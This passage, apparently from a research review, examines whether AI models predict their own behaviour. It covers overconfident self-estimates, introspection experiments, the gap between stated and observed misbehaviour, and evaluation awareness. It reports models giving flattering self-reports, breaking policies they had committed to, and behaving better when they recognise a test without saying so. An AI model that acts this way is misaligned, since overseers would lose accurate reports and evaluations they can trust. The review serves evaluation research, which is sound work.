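This may reflect easy tasks more than modesty, since Opus 5 typically scored about 97%. An agent that always estimated its score at 80% would look modest on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. On one program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same tendency in predictions made before the work starts. On the harder of two sets of computer tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. Predictions on that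 set were too high by 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. An overconfidence figure from one set of tasks therefore shouldn't be subtracted from estimates for a harder set.

Agents also tend to overestimate how long they will take. In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' time forecasts with separate runs of 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks and were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8. The corresponding figures were 66% and 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra, and 63% and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. The forecasts still rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol's were about three times the actual times on average, so dividing them by three would remove the constant part of the error.

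### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

A model could rank tasks well using only information about which ones are hard for most models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also have information specific to themselves. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals, then gave it the list in a separate conversation.

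Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

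The advantage disappeared on questions closer to the ones an analyst would ask. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a character in their story. GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?", while Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting this about itself. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on which models succeeded have no practical use, because it is easier to run the prompt and look at the answer.

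Later researchers have mostly disputed the explanation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model might work out the answer it would give and read off the second letter, which doesn't require observing its own thinking. In the settings that paper tested, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models tried to judge whether text came from a high or low temperature setting. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on other models'.

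How the model arrives at a prediction matters little to someone who only needs it to be accurate. The more serious limit is that the advantage has appeared for answers about one word long, but not for the long sequences of actions that matter in a risk scenario. This also weakens Kauk's suggestion that models' estimates of AI risk might come to be based on knowledge of their own abilities.

### What models say they would do, and what they do

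*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made the broadest comparison of stated and observed conduct. Its nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to a user who objects to a correct answer. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller ones. Each evaluation contained many situations. The researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in each situation, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and observed rates.

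They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows its own habits, its answers about itself should be better than its answers about agents in general.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
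| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, so the general question is not clearly worse. The best predictor didn't require asking the model anything. Someone who wants to know when a new model will give in to an insistent user would learn more from records of when other models gave in than from asking the new one.

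Not all of this counts against self-knowledge. On some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that each had almost no distinctive behaviour to know about. Even after the researchers accounted for other models' behaviour, a model's answers about itself added a little information when it had seen the exact questions. The frontier models showed no clear improvement over the smaller ones, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a slight advantage.

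The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 15 points below that of AI agents in general. On tests of ability, where a high rate is good, they estimated a higher rate for themselves than for agents in general. An analyst who can't run the situation should therefore ask about a capable AI agent in general, or use measurements of a similar model.

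Further training only partly solves the problem. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and their predictions improved for that kind of behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. Self-ratings did reflect a large change in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). Ordinary GPT-4.1 models rated their own misalignment close to zero, and versions that had become harmful through training rated theirs much higher. A model may be able to report that its conduct has changed a great deal without being able to predict which situations will lead it to misbehave.

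A model's general promise to follow a policy is even less informative. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes agents based on GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models that had to state their commitment to a policy before coming under pressure to break it. All of them expressed strong commitment in every run, but the GLM agents then broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, the Gemma agents in 2.9% and the DeepSeek agents in 5.5%. The promises were usually accurate, but because every run began with one, they couldn't be used to predict in which runs an agent would break the policy.

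People's answers to hypothetical questions can also differ from their conduct. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites psychological research in which answers to trolley-style dilemmas didn't predict what people did in real ones. In other work, the gap between answers and conduct grew as the description gave less context. This suggests describing the real situation to the model as fully as possible before asking what it would do.

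Describing an action differs from taking it. *SameFact* (2026) studies this difference using 300 pairs of safe and unsafe situations. Each situation's facts and proposed action stay the same across versions, but some versions tell the model that nothing will be carried out, so a different choice can't come from missing information. The paper reports that the same safety facts lead to different responses across interfaces.

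### When a scenario looks like a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which can affect both its prediction and its behaviour. A question about whether it would blackmail somebody looks like a check on its character, so the model may give the approved answer. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, models denied misbehaviour in every situation when the question named any particular model, but gave varied answers about AI agents in general. If the staged situation also looks artificial, the model may behave better in it than it would in real use.

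Agreement between a model's prediction and its behaviour in tests can be misleading. In an invented example, a model predicts that it will break a rule 2% of the time, but breaks it in 3% of test runs and 12% of similar cases in real use. The prediction is close to the test result, but both are well below the rate in real use.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measurements. Unprompted awareness is how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or answer, that it may be in a test. Prompted awareness is how well it can tell test records from real ones when asked, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that frontier models do this well above chance. A model may be able to recognise a test without ever mentioning it, so a reasoning trace with no such remark doesn't show that the model thought the situation was real.

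Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that remarks about being in a test had little effect on open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Training on documents about how evaluations work can also make a model score as safer without any such remarks.

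An analyst can measure part of the effect by running each scenario with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in an experiment on how models' own values bias their answers. Adding the sentence greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models and made them mention testing more often. The comparison is most informative when the answers differ. If they are the same, the model may respond to tests as it would to real situations, or it may have recognised the test without the sentence.

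Making a scenario more realistic reduces the problem but can change the question. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract bets with practical choices, such as whether to plant an experimental drought-resistant crop or a traditional one. The researchers note that the added detail changes the decision, since it may be sensible to take more risk with one kind of payoff than another. The remedy is to keep the material facts the same and change only the details that make the scenario look like a test, such as placeholder names.

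In the most serious scenarios, the task itself may show the model that it is being tested. AISI's researchers point out that models probably aren't yet doing many of the high-stakes jobs evaluators want to observe, so a model has good reason to be suspicious when given one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation. For ordinary work, evaluators can compare tests with records of real use, as AISI did with its own staff's coding assistant sessions.
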